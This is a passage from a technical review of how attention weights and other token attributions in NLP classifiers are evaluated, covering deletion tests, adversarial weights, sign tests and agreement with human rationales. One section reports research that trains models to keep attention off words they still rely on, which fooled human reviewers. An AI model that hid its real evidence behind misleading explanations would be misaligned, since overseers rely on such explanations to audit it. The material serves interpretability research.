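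Retraining can also make an attribution look worse than it is. Researchers usually compute attributions for the correct label, because masking evidence for wrong predictions would improve performance. If an attribution then marks "bad" only in negative reviews, ROAR masks the word there and leaves it in positive ones. The retrained model can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review, which raises its accuracy. Madsen and colleagues call this *class leakage* and think it explains why performance sometimes increased as they masked more of the bAbI texts. Recomputing the attribution helps only if the next round also masks "bad" in the positive reviews.

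### Training one model to accept masks

A model that learns to handle missing tokens before the test doesn't need to be retrained for each attribution. Hase and colleagues trained models this way with a few fixed deletion rates. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues use the full range of rates. They leave half the texts in each training batch complete and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in each of the others.

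On 16 datasets, this *masked fine-tuning* did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on complete texts. It needed more passes through the training data, up to roughly twice as many. The larger RoBERTa also trained unstably on two of the bAbI tasks, in as many as three of five runs.

Masks chosen by an attribution may still form patterns that random masking rarely produces, so the 2024 study also tests whether the masked inputs are in distribution. It first runs randomly masked validation texts through the model and records the distribution of the model's internal values. It then masks the test texts according to an attribution, measures how extreme their internal values are relative to that distribution, and combines the results into one p-value. A p-value below .05 counts as evidence that the texts are out-of-distribution. The masked texts passed this test consistently only after the model had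 undergone masked fine-tuning.

A pass means that the test detected no difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. The test also doesn't measure whether the predictions make sense. The researchers therefore checked that, on fully masked texts, the model does at least as well as always picking the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that.

The deletion test then follows recursive ROAR without the retraining. The evaluator masks the top-ranked tokens, recomputes the attribution on the masked text with the same model, and repeats until every token is masked. On SST-2, the unnormalised area between the curves was 16.6 points for leave-one-out, 13.7 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for simple gradients, all ranked by absolute value. Leave-one-out may score higher partly because it replaces tokens the same way the metric does. Attention was not among the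 nine attributions in the study.

This training change, like the one Hase and colleagues proposed, does not help with a classifier already in use. It also relies on the mask token from RoBERTa's pretraining, so it does not transfer directly to models that only predict the next token.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the same idea into a generative model from the start. They argue that most explanation methods probe a model that was never trained to make the explanation a valid means of examining its computation. They instead decide what a faithful explanation requires and train the model for it. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore text in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens had been randomly masked. The mask token therefore came to mean "no information at this position", and they consider inputs with removed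 tokens to be in distribution "by construction".

Training with random masks does not guarantee that an attribution's masks are equally familiar to the model, and a model that learned to restore missing words may predict the deleted one. The whole approach seems to reduce performance moderately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This gap reflects all of its interpretability constraints, not just the mask training.

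### Deleting fewer tokens

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine a milder form of mask training with a limit on how much the evaluator deletes. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs that have lost a random share of their elements, up to a limit β. During the test, they delete only some of the top-ranked tokens, choose them at random, and never exceed the same limit:

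number deleted = min(α × s, β × n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, s is the number of top-ranked tokens that count as the rationale, and α is the share of the rationale to delete.

Suppose a review has 100 tokens and its rationale has 40, with α = .5 and β = .1. Half the rationale is 20 tokens, but β limits deletions to 10% of the review, so the evaluator deletes 10 random tokens from the rationale. They repeat this many times and record how often the copy's prediction is still correct. F-Fidelity is the fall in accuracy from the full texts to the altered ones. A second version deletes tokens from outside the rationale, and there a smaller fall is better.

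The method needs much less compute than ROAR because it uses one fine-tuned copy of the model for all attributions. Training deletes tokens at random, so the choice of tokens cannot leak the class. However, the score still describes the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. The limit on how many tokens can be deleted also weakens the test when evidence is abundant. If a review contains 30 words of praise, deleting 10 of them may leave the prediction correct, even if the attribution found all 30.

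The limit can also help show how many tokens matter. Suppose the same review has ten equally important tokens and an attribution ranks them first. On average, the ten deleted tokens include five important ones with a rationale of 20 but only 2.5 with a rationale of 40, so the score falls. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the score rises until the rationale includes all of the most important group and falls once the rationale is large enough. The turning point therefore gives a rough estimate of the group's size.

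Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of noise to an attribution and checking whether the scores ranked the versions correctly. On images, F-Fidelity did much better than ROAR and ordinary deletion. On SST-2 and BoolQ, with an LSTM classifier, ordinary deletion recovered the order almost perfectly, and they recommend the simpler metrics for many text tasks.

That advice goes further than the test supports. Almost any reasonable metric can detect when noise has made an attribution worse. Comparing attention with integrated gradients is harder because the two may break the text in different ways. The changes in ranking that Hase and colleagues found occurred in this kind of comparison.

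### Deleting part of each embedding

The remedies so far treat all tokens in the rationale alike. If two attributions rank the same tokens first, they get the same comprehensiveness at that cut-off, even if one gives the top token nearly all the credit and the other divides it evenly. Zhao and Aletras therefore replace the cut-off with *soft deletion*, which damages every token to a degree that depends on its score. They set random elements of each embedding to zero:

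x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and eᵢ is a list of random ones and zeros. If aᵢ is the token's score, between 0 and 1, each element survives with probability 1 − aᵢ for *Soft-NC*, the soft version of normalised comprehensiveness, and with probability aᵢ for *Soft-NS*, the soft version of normalised sufficiency. With X for the full text, X′ for the damaged text and p for the probability of the predicted class, the formulas simplify to:

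Soft-NC = max(0, p(X) − p(X′)) / N

Soft-NS = 1 − max(0, p(X) − p(X′)) / N

N is the null difference, measured here with every embedding set to zero. As with the other normalised measures, higher is better.

Suppose a classifier gives "superb film" a .90 probability of being positive and gives two zeroed embeddings .50, so N is .40. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each embedding have ten elements, and let each surviving element add .03 for "superb" and .01 for "film". If the random draws match their averages, two attributions that both rank "superb" first score as follows:

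| Scores for "superb" and "film" | Elements left, Soft-NC | p(X′) | Soft-NC | Elements left, Soft-NS | p(X′) | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .8 and .2 | 2 and 8 | .64 | .65 | 8 and 2 | .76 | .65 |
| .6 and .4 | 4 and 6 | .68 | .55 | 6 and 4 | .72 | .55 |

Ordinary deletion of the top token would give both attributions .75 on each normalised measure. (Soft-NC and Soft-NS match here because the invented classifier simply adds up its evidence. They would usually differ if the words interacted.)

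The soft metrics depend on the size of the scores, but the most accurate scores don't get the best results. "Superb" contributes .30 of the .40, so the correct shares are .75 and .25. These would score .625 on average, less than .8 and .2 would, while the exaggerated scores 1 and 0 would get .75. The overall level of the scores also affects the result. An attribution that gives every token a score of 1 gets a perfect result on both measures, because Soft-NC then deletes everything and Soft-NS deletes nothing. Evaluators therefore have to put all attributions on a common scale first. The choice of scale biases the results by changing how much of the text is kept, and soft metrics for generated text have the same bias.

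Soft deletion needs no training and leaves the model unchanged. Zhao and Aletras argue that it is also more robust to unfamiliar inputs because it avoids masking whole tokens. They found that the soft metrics score real attributions above random ones more often than the ordinary metrics do. But an embedding with half its elements set to zero matches no word in the vocabulary, so the input may be unfamiliar in another way. The result also varies between random draws, so it is sensible to average over several.

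### The question behind each score

The remedies differ in which model produces the score, and so in what a high score means:

| Remedy | Model that produces the score | Question |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New models trained on the altered texts | Can a model still learn the task without these tokens? |
| Recursive ROAR | A series of new models, each with new attributions | Does this attribution method keep finding the remaining evidence, for this architecture and task? |
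| Masked fine-tuning | One model trained to accept masks | Which tokens does this model need when it knows that some may be missing? |
| F-Fidelity | A copy fine-tuned on small random deletions | Does deleting a few of the top-ranked tokens change the copy's predictions? |
| Soft-NC and Soft-NS | The original model | How does its confidence change when the damage to each token depends on the token's score? |

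For a classifier already in use, soft deletion is the only one of these methods that tests the classifier itself, though the doubt about unfamiliar inputs remains. Masked fine-tuning is a better option for a developer who has not yet trained the final model, because the developer can test and deploy the same model. Recursive ROAR suits a researcher who wants to choose an attribution method for an architecture and has the compute for dozens of training runs.

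## Testing the attention weights themselves and the sign of a token's effect

Deletion tests change the text, and the model then computes new attention weights. Other tests keep the text fixed and either change the weights or compare them with other attributions of the same prediction. If very different weights produce the same prediction, a heat map of the original weights may reveal little about why the model made that prediction.

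In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation. Attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly tested BiLSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with a single attention layer that gives each token one weight.

### Agreement with other attributions

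For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens by attention weight, by the size of the gradient and by the size of the leave-one-out effect, then computed Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings. They repeated this with a simpler averaging model, in which the vector for each token depends on that token alone. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two predicted classes:

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
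|---|---|---|---|
| SST (review snippets) | .38–.40 | .33–.34 | .69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | .37 | .30–.31 | .65–.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | .08–.13 | .05–.14 | .65–.66 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | .42–.43 | .42–.44 | .81 |
| bAbI-2 (artificial questions) | .17 | .11 | .84 |

Gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than attention did with either, except on the SNLI sentence pairs. A likely cause, based on the averaging model, is that the vector at each position in a BiLSTM, as in a transformer, also contains information from other words.

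A low correlation between two rankings shows that they differ, but not which one is wrong. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three related attributions on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In the BiLSTM, the other attributions had an average correlation of .43 with each other and .18 with attention. In DistilBERT, where the paper used attention rollout, the figures were .11 and .17, so rollout agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with each other. If low agreement were a reason to reject attention, it would also be a reason to reject LIME and integrated gradients.

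Even methods with a common theoretical basis can disagree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, which average a token's effect over the orders in which tokens can be added, but their rankings had a correlation of only .28 across both models. Neely and colleagues argue that a ranking captures a small part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful. They recommend that evaluators stop using agreement as a measure of quality unless they know the correct ranking.

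Kendall's correlation also counts every pair of tokens equally, including pairs of unimportant ones. Suppose two attributions for a ten-token text rank the same two tokens first and second but put the other eight in unrelated orders. Of the 45 pairs of tokens, they agree on the 17 that include a top token and on about half of the other 28, so the correlation averages 17/45, or .38, even though both attributions would highlight the same two words. Jain and Wallace found about the same correlation between attention and gradients on review snippets.

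Jain and Wallace already reply to this objection that noise from unimportant tokens should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, as well as the correlations in the averaging model. That is a good argument against blaming noise for the whole gap. But they concede that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important tokens, which their test did not examine separately.

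### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors that the BiLSTM had computed for a text and randomly reassigned the attention weights among them. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a .01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only .006.

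They also searched for *adversarial weights*, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but keep the output within .01 (or .05 for question answering) of the original output. For the same review, the adversarial weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", and the probability stayed at .01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and .69 for weights that fall on entirely different tokens. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to .69.

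This can happen when the vectors are similar. Suppose a review has three tokens, and the vectors at their positions would individually give log-odds of −4.0, −4.2 and −4.4 for the positive class. Any weighted average lies between −4.4 and −4.0, so when the model converts the log-odds into a probability, the result is between .012 and .018 regardless of the weights. Such similarity is plausible in a BiLSTM because information from the word "waste" can reach all three positions.

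The model in this example relies on the word "waste" but hardly on the attention weights. Shuffling the weights therefore barely changes the prediction, while deleting the word would change it. A heat map that highlights "waste" would identify the right word, even though the weight on it had almost no effect on the prediction.

The main exception in the experiments was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the BiLSTM predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these records are very strong evidence, so the prediction depends on the weight those words receive.

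### Whether the alternative weights are a fair comparison

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights for each text, so no trained model had produced the weights they found. The search was also loosely constrained, because an average IMDB review has 179 weights and the output is a single probability.

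Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. ­

Two incompatible heat maps for the same prediction are a problem if a heat map has to identify what the model relied on, but not if it only has to offer a plausible reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that demanding a unique explanation makes sense under the stricter definition.

They proposed four tests of their own, all on LSTM classifiers. In the simplest, they trained models with equal attention weights on every token and compared them with ordinary models. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best:

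| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | .775 | .706 |
| Anemia | .938 | .899 |
| IMDB | .902 | .879 |
| SST | .831 | .822 |
| AG News | .964 | .960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | .942 | .934 |

Learned attention hardly improves the model on the two news datasets, so shuffling the weights unsurprisingly changes little. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop these datasets. The baseline takes little compute and is worth running before any test that alters the weights.

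They trained eight models that differed only in their random seed. On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. On records in the diabetes dataset without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied a lot even without an adversary, so the adversarial weights found there are less impressive.

The third test in "Attention is not not Explanation" replaces the text-by-text search for weights with a complete adversarial model, trained to keep its predictions close to the original model's while moving its attention weights far from the original ones. For a given change in the predictions, the weights of these models diverged less than those from the text-by-text search. On IMDB, one adversarial model still reached a divergence of .615, close to the maximum of .69, with an F1 of .905. This result supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On the diabetes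 records, F1 fell to .690 at a divergence of .646.

The fourth test used attention weights from the LSTM to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The F1 scores were:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| Learned by the simple network | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
| From the ordinary LSTM | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
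| From the adversarial LSTM | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

Ordinary attention therefore tends to pick out words that are useful for the task, but this does not show that the LSTM relied on those words. The adversarial IMDB model classified reviews well (.905), although its attention weights were a poor guide for the simple network (.700). It must have obtained much of its evidence in ways that its attention weights did not reveal. Whether attention is informative thus depends on the model's training as well as its architecture.

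### Training attention to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention away from particular words while still using them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the share of attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose tasks in which these words were known to help, such as identifying the gender of a person in a biography from the pronouns. In the BERT models, they also prevented the forbidden words and the other words from attending to each other, so that information about the forbidden words could not leak into their neighbours. With λ = .1 and the penalty averaged over heads, the results were:

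| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Attention on the words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | .01% |
| Gender from pronouns | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | below .001% |
| Sentiment with an added neutral sentence | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | below .01% |

In the sentiment task, every word of the film review was forbidden. BERT kept its accuracy even though almost all of its attention weight was on an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. Smaller models did worse on this task, with the BiLSTM's accuracy dropping from 76.9% to 60.6%.

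Pruthi and colleagues traced two workarounds in the simpler models. The BiLSTM passed information about pronouns to neighbouring positions, so it still identified the gender in over 99% of biographies when the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to zero. A model that applied attention directly to word embeddings could not pass information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned pronoun embeddings with larger norms, which made up for their small attention weights. Norm-weighted attention might have exposed this second workaround because it takes those norms into account.

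The manipulation also misled people. Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies from the surgeon-or-physician task and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, although the manipulated models also used gender and were about as accurate. They rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated highlights at 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Three participants is a very small sample, but the drop from 66% to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

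The study is strong evidence against accepting attention maps from a developer who has a reason to hide something. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, since someone has to add the penalty deliberately. The wrapper that inflates comprehensiveness is also a deliberate addition, so being open to manipulation does not by itself make attention worse than the usual metrics.

### Zeroing weights until the decision flips

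Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a weaker requirement than Jain and Wallace. They tested whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the rest of the model. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. They repeated this with the next highest weight until a *decision flip*, a change in the predicted class. If another ranking flips the decision after fewer removals, the highest attention weights do not identify the smallest set of vectors that the decision depends on.

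For example, suppose three sentences have attention weights of .5, .3 and .2 and would, on their own, give log-odds of +1, +3 and −3 for the positive class. The weighted sum is .8, so the model predicts "positive". Removing the first sentence changes the other weights to .6 and .4 and the sum to .6, which is still positive. Removing sentences in order of attention weight therefore flips the decision only after the second removal. Removing the second sentence alone is enough to flip it, because the remaining weights become .71 and .29 and the sum becomes −.14.

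Serrano and Smith compared attention with a random order, with the gradient with respect to each attention weight, and with attention × gradient. They used five- and ten-class classifiers for product reviews, film reviews and question topics. Some models applied their final attention layer to sentences and others to words.

The attention order usually did better than the random order but clearly worse than the two orders that used gradients. In each of the 16 models with an encoder that mixes information between words, the gradient order flipped the decision first on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. The gradient order has an advantage because it estimates the effect of a small change in the same weights that the test sets to zero. Even so, its earlier flips prove that smaller sets of weights could change the decision and that the attention order missed them.

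In recurrent models that attend to sentences, zeroing neither the top weight nor a random one changed the decision in about 84 to 90% of texts. In recurrent models that attend to hundreds of words, many texts required removing a large share of the weights to change the decision. This may be partly because the evidence is redundant, as when several sentences in a question are about sport.

The encoder also made a large difference. Decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder mixed each word with only two neighbours on each side, and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without one, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better. Jain and Wallace's results with their averaging model fit the same pattern, in which attention weights become harder to interpret as the vectors they weight mix more words.

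### From recurrent models to transformers

Among these experiments on altered weights, only those of Pruthi and colleagues included BERT. One would expect the weights to matter more in a transformer, where attention is what moves information between positions, than in the recurrent models, where the encoder has already done this before attention is applied.

Neely and colleagues provide some evidence for this. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, making all attention weights equal reduced DistilBERT's accuracy from .779 to .599, while the BiLSTM's fell only from .667 to .659. On IMDB, DistilBERT's accuracy fell only from .890 to .879. The finding that a model performs almost as well with equal attention weights therefore also holds for transformers on some tasks, but not on others.

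The problem of mixed vectors does carry over, because BERT blends tokens more with every layer. This also makes the zeroing test hard to transfer. If an evaluator zeroes weights only in BERT's last layer, the residual connection still passes on the information that the classification position collected in the eleven layers below. A decision that flips only after many weights are zeroed would then reveal little about the words. Zeroing a token's weights in every layer avoids this, but it effectively deletes the token by blocking attention to it, so it has the problems of any deletion test.

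*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* is a later contribution to the debate.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that Jain and Wallace, like their critics, rely mainly on experiments. It also cites a 2022 overview for the claim that attention's usefulness as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

### Checking the direction of a token's effect

All the rankings in Jain and Wallace's correlations ignored whether a token supported the prediction or opposed it. Liu and colleagues test exactly this. They take the token whose score has the largest absolute value, delete it, and record the change in the probability of the predicted class. If p(X) is the original probability and p(X \ t) is the probability without token t, a *sign violation* occurs when:

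score(t) × (p(X) − p(X \ t)) < 0

Deleting a token with a positive score should lower the probability of the model's prediction, and deleting one with a negative score should raise it. Raw attention is never negative, so it fails whenever deleting its top token raises the probability. For raw attention, the test is therefore to count how often comprehensiveness is negative when the rationale is only that token.

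Liu and colleagues also tried two partial versions of attention × gradient, one that uses only the sign of the gradient and one that uses only its size. The share of violations was:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

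The models for Yelp and AG News were LSTMs and convolutional networks with one attention layer. VQA 2.0 consists of questions about images, so a "token" there can be an image region.

Liu and colleagues attribute raw attention's failures to its lack of negative scores, but the two partial versions suggest that it also often ranks the wrong token first. In a model with one attention weight per token, multiplying by the sign of the gradient keeps the same top token and only corrects the direction of its effect. Multiplying by the size of the gradient leaves every score positive but can change the top token. On Yelp, each version removes about half of the violations.

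Existing metrics did not detect these failures. For LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images, Liu and colleagues grouped predictions by how often they violated the sign test and compared the groups on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and two other metrics. The scores were nearly the same in every group. One reason is that their versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency average over the top 5 to 50% of tokens, so a single token with the wrong sign has little influence, and lower-ranked tokens often had the right sign.

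Averaged over all datasets and models, the results were:

| Attribution | Violations, simpler models | Comprehensiveness, simpler models | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .425 | .060 | .468 | .028 |
| Raw attention | .309 | .248 | .454 | .136 |
| Input × gradient | .121 | .310 | .501 | .090 |
| Integrated gradients | .095 | .370 | .419 | .120 |
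| Attention × gradient | .069 | .359 | .287 | .127 |
| Chefer et al. 2021 | – | – | .212 | .318 |

Raw attention does better than input × gradient on comprehensiveness in the two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT (.136 vs. .090). Both are vision-language models, so this result is not evidence about text classifiers such as BERT. Input × gradient does better in the simpler models, which include all the text-only ones.

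In the transformers, raw attention has almost the same violation rate as random scores, although its comprehensiveness is much higher. Attention × gradient also does far worse in the transformers than in the simpler models. Its transformer average is 28.7%, so far above the 6% on VQA 2.0 that the latter probably comes mostly from simpler models. In a separate experiment on Yelp and SST, Liu and colleagues found that violations increased for almost all attributions as they added layers to the simpler models.

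### Whether to judge an unsigned score on sign

An obvious objection to applying this test to raw attention is that the test interprets a positive weight as support for the prediction, but attention weights have no sign and so can't distinguish support from opposition. Even a perfect ranking of tokens by size of effect would fail whenever the strongest word opposes the prediction, as "revelatory" might in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance".

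Liu and colleagues justify the test by arguing that readers take the highlighted words as the reasons for a prediction, and that someone who sees "revelatory" highlighted under the label "negative" will be misled or confused. That seems right when a developer presents the map as evidence for the prediction. If the developer presents it only as a list of influential words, the fair test is whether deleting the top word changes the probability much in either direction.

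The violation rate also weights all violations equally, so a rise of .001 counts as much as a large one, even though the replacement rule alone could have caused it. Averaging over several rules, as Liu and colleagues do, reduces this risk, but they acknowledge that noise in the model can still affect the result. An evaluator can ignore changes below a small threshold and report the average size of the remaining violations alongside their frequency. It is also fairer to compare an unsigned score with attention × size of gradient than with a signed attribution, because only the signed attribution can mark a word as counter-evidence.

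## Measuring agreement with human rationales

Deletion tests and sign tests check an attribution against the model, while another common test compares it with human judgments. Annotators mark the words that justify the correct label, and the evaluator scores how closely the attribution's top-ranked tokens match those words. This score measures plausibility and can be computed without running the model again.

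### Token F1, IOU-F1 and AUPRC

For example, a person reads the ten-token review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout" and marks "acting is superb" as the evidence for a positive label. Attention ranks "superb", "acting" and "plot" highest.

*Token F1* treats the two selections as sets of tokens. Precision is the share of the attribution's tokens that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's tokens that the attribution picked:

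F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Attention picked three tokens, the person marked three, and they share two, so precision, recall and F1 are all .67.

*IOU-F1* compares spans, which are unbroken stretches of text. IOU, or "intersection over union", is the number of tokens that two spans share divided by the number they cover together. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted span as a match if its IOU with a marked span is above .5, and compute F1 from the matches. In the example, the three tokens with the most attention form three separate spans. "Acting" and "superb" each have an IOU of .33 with the marked span, and "plot" has 0, so nothing matches and IOU-F1 is 0. If the second "is" had ranked third instead of "plot", the three tokens would have formed exactly the marked span, and IOU-F1 would have been 1.

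Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, compare whole selections instead of single spans, and count an IOU of exactly .5 as a match. In the example, the two selections share two tokens and cover four in total, so their IOU is .5 and this version gives a score of 1. The same three tokens get 0 or 1 depending on which version of IOU-F1 the evaluator uses.

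Wang and colleagues found even their own version of IOU-F1 too coarse for rationales made of single words, because most overlaps fell below .5. IOU-F1 can also rank two models in the opposite order from token F1. On English reading comprehension, attention from the larger of two RoBERTa models had the better token F1 (.266 against .226) but the worse IOU-F1 (.013 against .026). IOU-F1 suits models that extract phrases or sentences, but attention usually highlights scattered words, so token F1 is the better choice if the evaluator has a sensible cut-off.

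The *area under the precision-recall curve*, or AUPRC, does not require a cut-off. The evaluator adds tokens one at a time, from highest score to lowest, records precision and recall at each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A common way to estimate the area is to average the precision at each marked token. If the second "is" comes fourth in attention's ranking, the marked tokens are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, with precisions of 1, 1 and .75, and the AUPRC is .92. If it comes last, the AUPRC drops to .77, although the top three tokens and the token F1 stay the same. People tend to mark whole phrases, so an attribution can lose points for giving low scores to the small words inside them.

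An AUPRC means little without its random baseline, which rises with the share of the text that people marked. Random rankings of the ten-token review average .45. In ERASER, random scores get .014 on Evidence Inference, which consists of long medical articles, and .594 on CoS-E, which consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Attention's .506 on Evidence Inference is therefore far above chance, while its .606 on CoS-E is barely above it. The random baseline has to be run because the share of marked text doesn't reliably predict it. In CoS-E, people marked only about 27% of the text, far below the random score of .594.

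### How people mark rationales

DeYoung and colleagues assembled ERASER from existing datasets and paid for additional annotations. Two fluent English speakers annotated film reviews, taking about five minutes each. For the medical articles, they hired four medical professionals, who took 31 minutes per article at an average cost of $13.

The instructions given to annotators affect which words they mark. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other. If the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, they could mark words only in the second. This rule lowers the score of an attribution that highlights the first sentence of such a pair, even if the model relied on that sentence. For the SST review snippets, Carton and colleagues used an algorithm to derive rationales from existing sentiment ratings of phrases,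 so no annotator marked those words as evidence.

Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, tied the marks more closely to people's own decisions by collecting maps of the words that crowd workers focused on while classifying Yelp reviews. They then compared these maps with attention weights by the overlap in words, the kinds of words chosen, and how sentiment depended on context.

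Agreement scores depend more on whether annotators are told to mark all the evidence or just enough of it than on any other instruction. For *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018), five students marked rationales in beer and hotel reviews and were told to keep them short and coherent but sufficient for the label. Under such instructions, an annotator who has marked "superb acting" in a film review has no reason to mark "moving music" as well. An attribution that highlights both phrases then loses precision, even though both support the label.

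In ERASER's validation sets, the ordinary annotations cover 7.5% of each film review, and annotations meant to be exhaustive cover 19.1%. If an attribution picks exactly the exhaustive set, and the ordinary annotations all lie within that set, then scoring the attribution against the ordinary annotations gives a recall of 1 but a precision of only .39, so its token F1 is .56. Recall can show whether an attribution found all the evidence only if people marked all of it.

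Wang and colleagues tried to collect both kinds of rationale from the same annotation. Their annotators first marked all the evidence in a text, then divided it into sets. Each set had to be enough for a person to reach the right answer, with no token that could be dropped. The evaluator scores an attribution against the set it matches best. English sentiment texts had 2.1 such sets on average, so a single short rationale would often have left out valid evidence. More experienced annotators rated every rationale, sent weak ones back, and discarded those that still failed after three rounds.

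Researchers sometimes disagree about which kind of rationale a dataset contains. DeYoung and colleagues treat the marks in e-SNLI as more or less exhaustive, while Wang and colleagues rate them as neither exhaustive nor sufficient.

People also disagree with each other. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

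Suppose a second person marks only "superb" in the ten-token review. The two people agree on eight of the ten tokens, or .80. But they both leave most tokens unmarked, so chance alone would give an agreement of .3 × .1 + .7 × .9 = .66. Kappa is therefore (.80 − .66)/(1 − .66), or .41.

ERASER's datasets do better than that:

| Dataset | Share of text marked | Kappa | Token F1 between people | AUPRC of random scores |
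|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 7.1% | .62 | .62 | .074 |
| CoS-E | 27.1% | .62 | .65 | .594 |
| Film reviews | 7.5% (19.1% if exhaustive) | .71 | .80 | .259 |
| MultiRC | 18.5% | .73 | .75 | .186 |
| e-SNLI | 25.6% | .74 | .80 | .357 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 21.6% | .85 | .87 | .244 |

These values probably overstate human agreement slightly, because for BoolQ, film reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each person with a majority vote that included that person's own marks. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. The table still gives a rough ceiling for attributions. On BoolQ, a token F1 of .60 would be about as good as a person's.

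### Human rationales in deletion tests

If people mark the right evidence and the model uses it, human rationales should score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets and found that they often don't. With RoBERTa, keeping only the marked words lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of .23 on e-SNLI and .15 on MultiRC, giving sufficiency scores of .77 and .85 (reversed so that 1 is best). Comprehensiveness ranged from about .3 to .5 across the six datasets, with e-SNLI highest and film reviews second.

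These averages are middling, but scores for individual texts can be close to zero, for different reasons. In two examples, the annotator's marks were incomplete. To check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and sufficiency was .005. In an abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one insult and missed another, so deleting the marked insult changed almost nothing and comprehensiveness was .001. But in an e-SNLI pair where a man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" down in the other, the annotator marked the two words that conflict, and sufficiency was still only .002. Carton and colleagues attribute this score to the model, which had not learned to recognise the contradiction from those words.

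A fall in probability also need not mean a wrong answer. When RoBERTa received only the marked words, its accuracy dropped on e-SNLI but rose on MultiRC, although both rationales looked somewhat insufficient by probability. Carton and colleagues also trained models on the marked words alone. In four of the six datasets, a model that saw only the marked words, with or without this training, was more accurate than the ordinary model was on full texts. Their overall assessment was:

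| Dataset | Share of text marked | Accuracy from the marked words | Relation between the marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 19.1% | Poor | Redundant |
| SST | 34.6% | Poor | Redundant |
| Film reviews | 11.3% | Strong | Redundant |
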